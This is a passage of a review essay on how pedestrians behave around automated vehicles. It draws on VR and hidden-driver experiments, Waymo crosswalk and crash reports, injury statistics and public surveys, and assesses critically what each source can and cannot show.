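Other comparisons in virtual reality are just as inconclusive. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) reviews a Dutch experiment in which most people declined a 4-second gap in front of an automated vehicle, while more than half accepted it in front of a human-driven one, but vehicle type had no significant effect in the full statistical analysis. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri,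 Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) uses measures of how close people came to a collision to sort crossing sessions into profiles, from risk-accepting to highly cautious. In Toronto, the mix of profiles did not differ significantly between sessions with only automated vehicles and sessions with only human-driven ones. Al-Haideri and colleagues suggest that the effect of automation depends on the context.

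### Hidden drivers in California and Delft

In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen with fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". The driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat and steered from the bottom of the wheel. Over three days on the Stanford campus, cameras recorded 67 people meeting the car, 49 at the exit of a car park and 18, mainly cyclists, at a traffic circle.

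The disguise convinced most of the 30 people interviewed. Of these, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 believed it was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed as usual. Only two of the 67 pedestrians clearly went out of their way to avoid walking in front of the car, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started moving again just as people were about to cross. Other pedestrians slowed or stopped for a moment when the car moved off again, and some looked repeatedly for a driver.

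These results suggest that a missing driver bothers people less than erratic motion does. But Rothenbücher and colleagues did not run the same encounters with a visible driver, so they could not measure the effect of the driver's absence. Walking in front of the car was also not particularly bold, because pedestrians had right of way at the car park exit and cars had to stop there. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people exploit automated cars.

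*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on a closed road in Delft. A fake driver sat behind the wheel of a Toyota Prius while the passenger drove with a joystick. The fake driver watched the road, ignored it or held up a newspaper, and in some trials the car carried "self-driving" signs. The ethics committees did not allow participants to step onto the road, so each of the 24 participants stepped forward at the first moment they would cross and stepped back at the last moment they would still cross.

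The clearest comparison is between an attentive driver and one with a newspaper. The joystick controlled the car in both cases. When the car came from the left, participants stepped back when it was 18.0 metres away with the attentive driver and 17.2 metres away with the newspaper. When it came from the right, the distances were 20.9 and 21.0 metres. These differences are much smaller than the 6 to 9 metres by which individual distances typically varied. In another condition the driver really drove, but he drove faster, so that condition cannot isolate the effect of automation.

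However, the disguise was much less convincing than at Stanford. Of the 20 people who gave usable answers, nine thought someone had driven the car throughout, and only nine thought it had driven itself at least some of the time. Almost everyone also stepped back before the car began to slow, so the experiment could not show how people respond to yielding. It suggests that a newspaper or a sign has little effect on the gap people accept from a slow car, at least when half of them doubt that it is automated.

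### Driverless pods in London

Hulse studied real automated vehicles during a 2018 trial in Greenwich. Four driverless pods carried passengers and a steward at 15 km/h along a path shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers stood unobtrusively nearby and recorded 66 people crossing in front of or behind an approaching pod, or waiting for it. They also recorded 264 encounters in which people and pods passed each other along the path.

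At the crossing point, 48% of pedestrians went in front of the pod, 41% started across and went behind it, and 11% waited. Hulse had no human-driven vehicles at the site for comparison, so she used figures from earlier research.

| Behaviour at an unmarked crossing | Greenwich pods | Earlier studies of human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not wait for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
| Was inattentive, for example using a phone | 17% | 42% |
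| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% |
| Sped up while crossing | 9% | 21–32% |

On its own, the first row supports Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will be bolder around automated vehicles. But people may well have been bolder here because the pods were slow, whereas the earlier studies mostly concerned ordinary cars on ordinary roads. Hulse classes gaps of 10 metres or less as objectively unsafe, and about three-quarters of those who did not wait accepted such a gap. Yet a pod at 15 km/h takes 2.4 seconds to cover 10 metres. Someone at the edge of its path needs only about 1.3 seconds to walk across its width, so crossing with a 10-metre gap is tight but hardly reckless.

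People gave way much more often when passing a pod. When a pod came towards them, 95% moved aside, and 73% did so when it came from behind. Hulse contrasts this with earlier studies of shared spaces, in most of which pedestrians took priority over human-driven vehicles more often than they gave way. People in groups were less likely to move aside than people alone. However, no motor vehicles had used the path before the trial, so people may have been reacting to a motor vehicle on the path, whether or not it was automated.

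Pedestrians showed little sign of deliberately exploiting the pods. One man stayed in front of a pod on purpose and made it follow him slowly, and another pressed his face to a pod's window, which forced it to stop. This resembles the minibus trials that Camara and colleagues described, in which only a few people tested the vehicle.

Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the borough. On average, they thought pedestrians would be at about the same risk around automated vehicles as around human-driven ones. She concludes that the results did not support Millard-Ball's prediction, though behaviour could change as people gain experience. The survey is evidence against his premise that people already feel safer around these vehicles. The crossing data are harder to interpret, because people took more chances than in the earlier studies, but this may have been reasonable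 around a slow pod.

### How researchers measure acceptability

All these studies use crossing behaviour or reported feelings as evidence of how people regard the vehicle, but a single measure can mislead. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, divide the possible measures into four domains. They designed the scheme for human drivers who meet automated vehicles, but most of it also applies to pedestrians, as the last column of the table illustrates.

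| Domain | What it covers | Possible measure at a crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | How safe and comfortable the person feels | Ratings, heart rate |
| Perception | Whether the vehicle's behaviour is clear and socially fitting | Asking whether the car is stopping or passing |
| Effort | The mental work of dealing with the vehicle | Time spent watching it |
| Ability | How well the vehicle completes its task | Collisions, delay |

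Willingness to cross does not fit neatly into one domain. A pedestrian may cross because she understands the car, trusts it or is in a hurry, and she may cross even though she resents how close it stopped. How willingness is recorded also matters. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* cites advice to have participants actually walk rather than press a button or move a slider, because walking is more realistic.

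Hesitation and head movements can reveal doubts that people never mention. *ROBOPOL* (2025) describes a virtual-reality study of a robot that helps pedestrians at crossings. The researchers recorded head direction 30 times a second, because head turns near the kerb can be a sign of uncertainty. But many people at Stanford turned their heads because they had never seen a car without a driver. Scarì and colleagues list heart rate among the more reliable signs of stress, but walking and excitement also raise it.

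Researchers can also ask people directly, by questionnaire or by having them report how safe they feel during the encounter. The wording matters a great deal, because the same people can appear trusting or wary depending on the question. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of displays on multi-lane streets, 81.5% of participants believed that automated vehicles improve safety and intended to use them, but only 36% fully trusted the vehicles' behaviour and safety in operation.

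Scarì and colleagues tested their scheme on motorway merging. Twenty people drove in a simulator, believing that they would meet only each other, but a computer controlled the other car in half the trials. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 with human drivers. This nearly fourfold difference is a concern, although it was not statistically significant. Other measures showed a problem more clearly, as drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and less often reported feeling safe after merging with it.

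Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that some cars behaved differently. Five of them said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. The same unease can lead people to act in opposite ways. At a kerb, one uneasy pedestrian might hurry across while another waits, and a researcher who recorded only their crossing decisions would count the first as accepting the car.

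What people say can also differ from what they do. Most of the Delft participants said that the car's appearance had influenced them, but their stepping distances hardly changed. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues also describe a Swedish experiment with 13 people, most of whom said they were unwilling to cross in front of a car with an inattentive driver or none at all. At Stanford, nearly everyone walked in front of such a car. The two settings differed, and the Stanford pedestrians had right of way, so this does not prove that stated unwillingness has no bearing on behaviour. Recorded behaviour is probably the better guide to whether someone will step out, but researchers still have to ask pedestrians whether they found the car's behaviour fitting.

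### Who took part, and for how long

People can take risks in virtual reality that could kill them on a street. Lee and colleagues excluded one participant from their headset experiment because the car hit them in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was slowing for the traffic light. The other participants still crossed in more than half of the trials where the car was slowing for the light. Researchers need to compare such behaviour with what pedestrians do on real roads to learn how far it carries over.

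Most participants were also young, healthy volunteers. They were aged 20 to 36 in the headset experiment and 19 to 30 in Delft. Tian and colleagues included people up to age 67 but excluded anyone with serious mobility problems. We can therefore learn little from these samples about slow walkers, who depend most on the car to brake. Hulse observed whoever came past, but only four of the 66 pedestrians she saw crossing were older adults.

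Novelty probably made people more forgiving. At Stanford, one person who disliked the car creeping forward said they would have been more annoyed with a human driver, because the automated car was an interesting idea. Someone who meets such a car every day may be less patient. The campus is also in Silicon Valley, and people who enjoyed the encounter may have been more willing to stop for an interview.

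In most of these experiments the car also followed a fixed script. Scarì and colleagues point out that studies of pedestrians tend to use vehicles that cannot react to them. If the pedestrian hesitates, the car carries on as programmed, so researchers cannot observe how the two would respond to each other. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues instead linked two simulators so that a human driver and a pedestrian could react to each other. Researchers could test a learned driving policy in a similar set-up by putting it in the driver's place.

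Finally, people had little time to learn how the vehicles behaved. The Delft experiment lasted about an hour per person, and most people at Stanford presumably met the car only once. Still, people can evidently adjust to a vehicle within an hour, since participants in the headset experiment became more cautious over 90 trials, even though the car yielded in 80% of them. To test whether pedestrians become bolder around cars that always yield, as Millard-Ball expects, researchers would have to let the same people meet such cars for weeks or months.

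## Driverless cars observed on public streets

On a public street, the car's software responds to what the pedestrian does instead of following an experimenter's script, and the pedestrian is actually trying to get somewhere. But nobody controls the conditions, and much of the evidence consists of encounters that someone thought worth filming or reporting. These encounters can show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

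### Stopping without giving way

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while trying out self-driving cars. The researchers analysed sequences in depth instead of counting events across the whole collection.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but then the car starts to move and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

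The family behaved sensibly. They took the car's slowing as an offer to let them cross, and declined it. When the car stopped anyway and stayed there, they had good reason to think it was yielding. Eleven seconds is about four times as long as a person needs to walk across one lane, so the car lost more time than it would have by letting them cross at once.

In *Walking with Robots*, a study of airport cleaning robots, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) use the term "halting" for when a car stops without an obvious reason, so other people can't tell whether it is yielding to them. If the car moves off just as they do, both may stop again, and it is unclear who should go. The freezing robot problem is mainly about a machine losing time, but halting can also endanger pedestrians, because a stationary car looks like one that is giving way.

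Self-driving cars have similar trouble with other cars. At an American four-way stop, drivers go roughly in order of arrival, and when two arrive at about the same time, they use small movements to settle who goes first. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), a self-driving car tends to stop and take a long time to decide. It sometimes sets off at the same moment as another car, and then stops again.

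*Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, published in The Conversation, suggests that the cars stop because developers treat stopping as a neutral choice when the software cannot interpret a situation. The software also puts people into very broad categories. It may classify both someone marching in a demonstration and someone running for a bus as pedestrians, although a human driver would expect them to move differently. The car apparently did not take the family's wave into account either.

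Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, points out in the Stockholm University article that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so even stopping is an action that other people must interpret. She suggests that when people make room for a vehicle, it should take the opportunity quickly. The Conversation article proposes designing cars to use gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping to make and accept offers. With the family, the car could have responded to the wave by keeping a steady speed, or it could have stopped well back and waited until they had crossed.

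We cannot judge from the videos how common halting is, since people probably upload the more interesting drives. Some of the footage probably also shows software at least five years out of date, because Brown was already presenting work on halting in September 2021, according to Digital Futures' *The halting problem* (2021). The problem has not disappeared, though. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature lists a Bloomberg report from December 2025 about Waymo cars that froze and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco.

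### A crosswalk test in San Francisco

Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have long known that crosswalks without signals are difficult. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) describes "a delicate dance" at such crosswalks on Shoreline Boulevard in Mountain View, California. The road has three lanes in each direction, and traffic moves at 35 mph (56 km/h). Bright signs mark the crosswalks at many smaller intersections, but no traffic lights or stop signs protect them.

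Eight years later, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, also on a road with a 35 mph limit. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarised his column on 31 December 2024. Fowler would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it stopped. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes him as saying that he documented more than a dozen cars failing to yield within a week. Some passed him while he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

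He tried to cross more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. He could not work out why. The cars stopped only some of the time when traffic was lighter, when there was a second pedestrian, or when he put a foot in the road. Darting into the street did make them stop, but this is unsafe.

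This is a small test. If 6 out of 20 cars stop, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Fowler concedes that many human drivers don't stop for pedestrians either. A fair comparison would require counting how many human drivers stop at the same crosswalk.

Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including whether the person is moving forward. They also consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles, and might not stop if cars in adjacent lanes don't yield. The company acknowledged that its cars could improve around pedestrians, but did not admit breaking any law.

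It makes sense for a car to predict whether someone will cross. At 56 km/h, a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 49 metres to stop, so it must start braking about three seconds before it would otherwise reach the crosswalk. If it braked this early for everyone standing near a kerb, it would make many pointless stops.

A pedestrian's decision depends partly on what the car does. Fowler waited for the car to slow before he walked on, while the software checked for forward motion before slowing the car. The software can therefore misclassify a careful pedestrian as someone who does not intend to cross. If it predicts that he will wait and the car keeps its speed, he does wait, which makes the prediction correct. A driving policy trained or tested on such encounters could score very well on prediction while rarely giving way to careful people. It would also give way to anyone bold enough to dart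 out, which would encourage the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts.

Fowler's main objection is that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, so Waymo's prediction about what he will do should not override his right of way. A Slashdot reader quotes guidance from California's Department of Motor Vehicles that pedestrians have the right of way in marked and unmarked crosswalks. Lawyers might argue over whether someone standing still with one foot on the paint is already crossing. But if the law protects such a person, the car needs only to detect that they are in the crosswalk, though it would still need to predict the movements of people on the pavement.

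Philip Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that the cars should stop. He suggests that they stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, because this might encourage other drivers to stop too. Waymo's concern about adjacent lanes is reasonable, because a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane. Whether stopping helps therefore depends on how often those drivers also stop, which researchers could measure. Fowler also proposes a flashing beacon to signal to both people and software that someone wants to cross. Shoreline Boulevard already had push-button lights of this kind in 2016, but not every pedestrian used them.

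### From polite to assertive driving

Waymo's cars were once known for giving way to almost everyone. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley says that if a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go. By late 2025, a Waymo was more likely to go if it had arrived first.

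Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger told Bindley that her Waymo was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

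Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, where the rule against crossing a double yellow line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to go around the truck, as a human driver would. Abouelazm and colleagues could not find this kind of exception in published reward functions.

Waymo's change matters to Millard-Ball's argument because he assumed that automated cars would remain cautious. Waymo has shown that a company can make its cars less cautious when caution causes too many problems. But Ludwick attributed the change to disruption to traffic, so his explanation does not show that pedestrians were exploiting the cars.

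A more assertive car could be easier for pedestrians to predict. If the car in the family's encounter had continued when the adults waved, nobody would have had to jump back. In Fowler's case, however, the cars already continued too readily. Making a car more decisive may therefore reduce halting but also make the car less likely to yield at a crosswalk.

Bindley describes how Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. He was startled, and concluded that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive. Human drivers often do the same thing, but he found the manoeuvre uncomfortable. Because the car did not hit him, a crash record would not include it.

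Such accounts can't show how much the driving has changed overall. For that, Waymo would need to publish how often its cars yielded to pedestrians before and after the software updates, preferably on the same streets. Data on how long the cars waited after a pedestrian had passed would also help.

The evidence is clearer that the cars sometimes broke traffic rules. Bindley reports that police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents during one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, in some cases while students were getting on or off. Waymo said it would voluntarily recall the software. These reports don't show whether the push for assertiveness contributed, and Ludwick says the cars are designed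 to respect the rules of the road.

CNN published a longer investigation in 2026, based on government records, police reports and lawsuits. According to SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems, it creates new ones* (2026), CNN found that driverless vehicles were creating new difficulties for city agencies, regulators and emergency services. The problems included close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Such records help identify failures that companies do not publicize, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing how many encounters went well.

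### What the injury figures measure

Waymo's crash figures are much more favourable. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports the company's estimates up to the end of 2025, which compare its vehicles with human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo's estimate compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Any crash that causes an injury | 82% fewer |
| Crashes that trigger an airbag | 83% fewer |
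| Crashes that injure a pedestrian | 92% fewer |

A spokeswoman told Bindley in late 2025 that the cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver across San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta. The estimates through the end of 2025 should therefore cover at least that distance.

These are company figures. Waymo researchers also published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It found the same 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Peer review makes it more likely that the method is sound, but the researchers worked for the company whose cars they assessed.

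Understanding AI also reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and found that human drivers' mistakes seemed to have caused the overwhelming majority. This gives Waymo's claims some outside support, although the review relied on the company's own reporting.

Even with a fairly serious error in the benchmark, the reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians would still be large. Suppose the benchmark estimates that human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 100 crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars did so in 8. If that estimate was twice as high as it should have been, the correct human figure would be 50, and Waymo would still have 84% fewer such crashes. The evidence that these cars injure fewer pedestrians is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about how they behave at crosswalks.

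But the totals combine several years of driving. If the cars became more assertive during 2025, the earlier, more cautious driving could hide a recent change. Comparing older percentages with newer ones would not reliably show that change, because Waymo has used different measures. In late 2024, for example, Fowler cited a company figure of 57% fewer police-reported crashes, which includes crashes that injured nobody.

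Even a perfect injury count would not be enough to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. Suppose two fleets each meet 1,000 people waiting at crosswalks and injure no one, but one fleet stops for 900 of them and the other for 300. Pedestrians would hardly think the two fleets behaved equally well. Neither Fowler's dozen or more failed crossings nor a family jumping back onto the pavement would add to Waymo's injury total.

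A driverless fleet could reduce injuries by making people too nervous to cross. There is no evidence that this explains much of Waymo's record, and better detection and braking are more likely causes. But researchers can't detect this effect from crashes per mile alone. They would also need to know how many pedestrians the cars met, how many wanted to cross and how long they had to wait.

Driverless cars need not be rude to pedestrians to achieve a 92% reduction in injuries, though one might accept some rudeness in exchange for it. Stopping for someone already standing in a crosswalk mostly delays the passengers, and a claim that it also causes deaths would need evidence.

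### A child runs out in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with no safety operator on board hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that the school was within two blocks, and that other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles were nearby. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the child had minor injuries, and that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision.

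Waymo then compared the car with a computer model of a human driver and said that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This would be a much worse collision, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed and is more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The difference comes from a small advantage in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s² once they react, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The car must therefore start braking 2.3 metres earlier than the modelled human, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

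If Waymo's figures and model are right, the car reacted well once it could see the child. A real driver might also have been less attentive than the modelled one. But the comparison starts both the car and the modelled driver at 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether that speed was suitable for the street.

That choice could have decided the outcome. When a car brakes at rate b over distance d, its speed at impact is given by

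v² = v₀² − 2bd

where v₀ is its speed when it starts to brake. For the Waymo, 2bd equals 17² − 6², or 253 in these units. A car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at √253, which is 15.9 mph. On Waymo's rounded figures, approaching just over 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision altogether.

The same calculation gives about 9.6 mph for the modelled human. Both thresholds are probably a little too low, because a slower driver also covers less ground before braking. A human who noticed the school traffic and slowed early might have done better than an attentive driver who stayed at 17 mph. This foresight also matters under the British legal standard, which compares automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers.

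The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough near the school, given the time of day and the young pedestrians present. It expects to examine how the software is meant to behave in school zones and on surrounding streets. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separately investigating the cause of the crash.

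The car's behaviour after the impact also matters. A human driver could have got out to check on the child. According to the NTSB, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency number and later directed the car to move to the kerb. A car operated by Waymo's former rival Cruise did much worse in October 2023, when it hit a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet (6 metres), according to The Conversation article. The software was trying to clear the road and did not take account of the person who had just been hit.

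The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved a similar, earlier failure. An Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, where Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians. Schneier (2019), in *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident*, says that the system could not recognise all pedestrians and that the operator was probably distracted by streaming video. The investigators also criticised Uber's management of the project and the limited public oversight.

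The Tempe crash does not show how today's cars drive. The Waymo in Santa Monica detected a child running across the street and braked. But in Tempe, an assumption about where people cross affected what the software could recognise. At Fowler's crosswalk, an assumption about how people move when they intend to cross may have had a milder effect, making a cautious pedestrian look content to wait.

### Comparing pedestrians around different cars

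In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether people generally behave differently around automated cars, which a few dramatic encounters cannot show. They used Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 250,000 eleven-second driving scenes from six US cities.

The study classifies the car that collected the data, which carried visible laser scanners and cameras, as automated and every other vehicle as human-driven. It does not specify whether software was driving that car during the encounters, so the study is closer to a comparison between a car that looks automated and cars that do not. Pedestrians may have responded to the car's appearance, as in the experiments with hidden drivers.

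Pu and colleagues selected encounters in which the paths of a vehicle and a pedestrian overlapped and a predicted collision was less than five seconds away for at least one second. They call these encounters safety-critical, but a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop gently in five seconds, so some were probably ordinary. They also trained simulated pedestrians on the recordings and used them to generate many more encounters. The recorded and simulated results need to be kept separate.

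| | Data-collection car | Other vehicles | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters | 411 | 2,404 | Recorded |
| Mean walking speed | 1.08 m/s | 1.28 m/s | Recorded |
| Encounters | 29,934 | 29,934 | Generated |
| Share of avoidance events in which the pedestrian yielded | 46% | 37% | Generated |
| Conflict rate when both moved faster than 3.5 m/s | 77% | 85% | Generated |

The recorded pedestrians walked more slowly near the data-collection car. They may have been more cautious, but Pu and colleagues did not randomly assign pedestrians to vehicles, so the two groups could also have met different traffic or crossed at different kinds of places. The car's automation and appearance are therefore not the only possible explanations.

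Measurement errors could also contribute. The recorded pedestrians had an average acceleration of 2.91 m/s² near other vehicles and 1.38 m/s² near the data-collection car. The higher figure is implausible as an average, because someone accelerating at that rate would go from standing still to a normal walking speed in less than half a second. The car may have tracked the people near it more accurately because they were closer to its sensors. Tracking errors can make people appear to walk faster as well as accelerate more.

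Pu and colleagues also report that pedestrians reacted sooner to the data-collection car, with most reaction times between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. They took each reaction time to be the delay at which the pedestrian's acceleration best matched the vehicle's earlier acceleration. This is a doubtful measure of how quickly a pedestrian reacted, because she may speed up when a car brakes. The method makes more sense when one car follows another, since the second driver tends to brake after the first.

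The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one simulated pedestrian on encounters with the data-collection car and another on encounters with other vehicles. The simulated encounters contain no new observations of people, so any bias in the 411 recordings could reappear in all 29,934 sequences generated from the first model.

The 46% and 37% yielding rates do not measure how often real pedestrians yielded, because the vehicles in the generated encounters followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated pedestrian did. A car might brake because the original pedestrian had stepped out, even if the simulated one held back, so the two were not negotiating over who should go first. This makes it hard to say whether the result counts against the prediction that people exploit cars that yield, as it would if real pedestrians gave way more often to automated cars.

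Pu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the pedestrian model from that of the vehicle's motion by swapping the pedestrian models between vehicles. The pedestrian model trained around the data-collection car moved at a mean speed of 1.20 m/s when placed among other vehicles, compared with 1.28 m/s in the recordings. That is a drop of about 6%, although their text gives 14.7%. In the opposite swap, the simulated pedestrian averaged 2.17 m/s, twice the recorded speed of 1.08 m/s. This is a jogging pace, much faster than people moved in either set of recordings. The model was probably failing in situations unlike those it had learned from, so the swap is weak evidence of how the same person would respond to a different car.

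## Surveys and public consultations on how the vehicles should behave

Researchers can use surveys to ask pedestrians what they think of a car, which recordings of their movements around it don't show. Governments can also consult pedestrians before writing rules. The answers depend on who replies and on whether the question is about automated vehicles in general or a specific behaviour, such as how long a car waits before moving off.

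### Pedestrians in Philadelphia and Seattle

Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023), in *Pedestrians’ Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, surveyed 1,003 adults online in the Philadelphia and Seattle metropolitan areas. They chose these areas because Philadelphians have a reputation for crossing wherever they like, and Seattleites for waiting at the lights. About half of the respondents in each area said they felt less safe as pedestrians with driverless cars on the road, and about 14% felt safer. Roughly a third of those who followed the technology closely felt safer. Knowledge may reassure people, or people who already like the technology may read more about it.

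Respondents also chose one way for cities to manage encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars.

| Preferred measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Disable self-driving where there are many pedestrians | Just over a third |
| Limit driverless cars to 30 mph on urban streets | About 25% |
| Separate cars and pedestrians with fences or other obstacles | About 16% |
| Enforce jaywalking laws more strictly | About 14% |
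| Do nothing differently | Less than 14% |

About 60% therefore wanted to restrict the car and 30% the pedestrian. Fences and fines, which Millard-Ball expected some cities to adopt, were much less popular than limits on the vehicles. The speed limit is the only option that an engineer could enter directly into the software, but the researchers set it at 30 mph, and respondents could not choose a lower limit such as 20 mph.

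Guerra and colleagues also tested whether people would cross more freely around driverless cars. They randomly assigned each respondent to imagine streets where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. Respondents in the latter two groups first read that driverless cars stop automatically for pedestrians and may look like any other car. For each of 12 streets, every respondent then chose between crossing mid-block and walking to the nearest traffic lights.

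The table gives a rough idea of the results by applying the published coefficients to a 40-year-old woman who jaywalks less than three times a week and is a 2.5-minute walk from the lights.

| Her chance of crossing mid-block | No driverless cars | Half driverless | All driverless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way street, one lane, light traffic at 25 mph, good visibility | 60% | 52% | 64% |
| Two-way street, three lanes each way, heavy traffic at 35 mph, poor visibility | 6% | 4% | 4% |

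The kind of street matters far more than the kind of car, and the differences along each row are probably noise. Guerra and colleagues suggest that frequent jaywalkers may become bolder around driverless cars. People who jaywalked more than eight times a week had about 10 times the odds of crossing mid-block as infrequent jaywalkers when all cars were driverless, and 5 times the odds when none were. A real increase would fit Millard-Ball's argument, but both estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

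### Pittsburgh, where people had met test cars

Uber began testing automated cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed people soon afterwards and again two years later. Respondents to the first survey felt slightly more comfortable sharing the road with automated vehicles than with human drivers, according to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). The result surprised the group, particularly because many respondents also described close calls.

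Experience with automated vehicles could explain why these answers were more favourable than those from Philadelphia and Seattle. In the 2019 survey, 60% of respondents had been near one while walking or using a mobility device, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on MediaPost's *City Residents See Autonomous Vehicles As Making Streets Safer* (2019). But timing may also have mattered. The first Pittsburgh survey came before an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, while Guerra and colleagues asked their questions five years after her death.

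Another possible explanation is how BikePGH found its respondents. According to its *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, the group first emailed its 2,900 donor-members, of whom 321 replied. It then opened the survey to everyone and publicised it through its website, social media and news articles, which brought in 798 more responses. People who give money to a cycling group may have a low opinion of human drivers, so they could rate automated cars above human drivers without thinking highly of either. A citywide average can also hide disagreement. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, found demographic divides in the answers of more than 1,200 Pittsburgh pedestrians and cyclists.

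*Pittsburgh residents don't fear driverless vehicles, survey says*, by Brambila, reports that BikePGH made ten policy recommendations, including that automated vehicles be easy to identify and that the city create a procedure for reporting safety incidents. One cyclist had complained to the group of breaking an arm after a car operated by the developer Argo AI passed too closely. A spokesman for Ford's automated-vehicle business said that Argo had learned of the incident only that week, months after it happened. A public reporting procedure could catch such cases. Making the cars easy to identify has a drawback, because pedestrians who can recognise a cautious car can also take advantage of its caution.

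### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is turning public views into a legal test. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Courts already use the careful and competent driver as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely.

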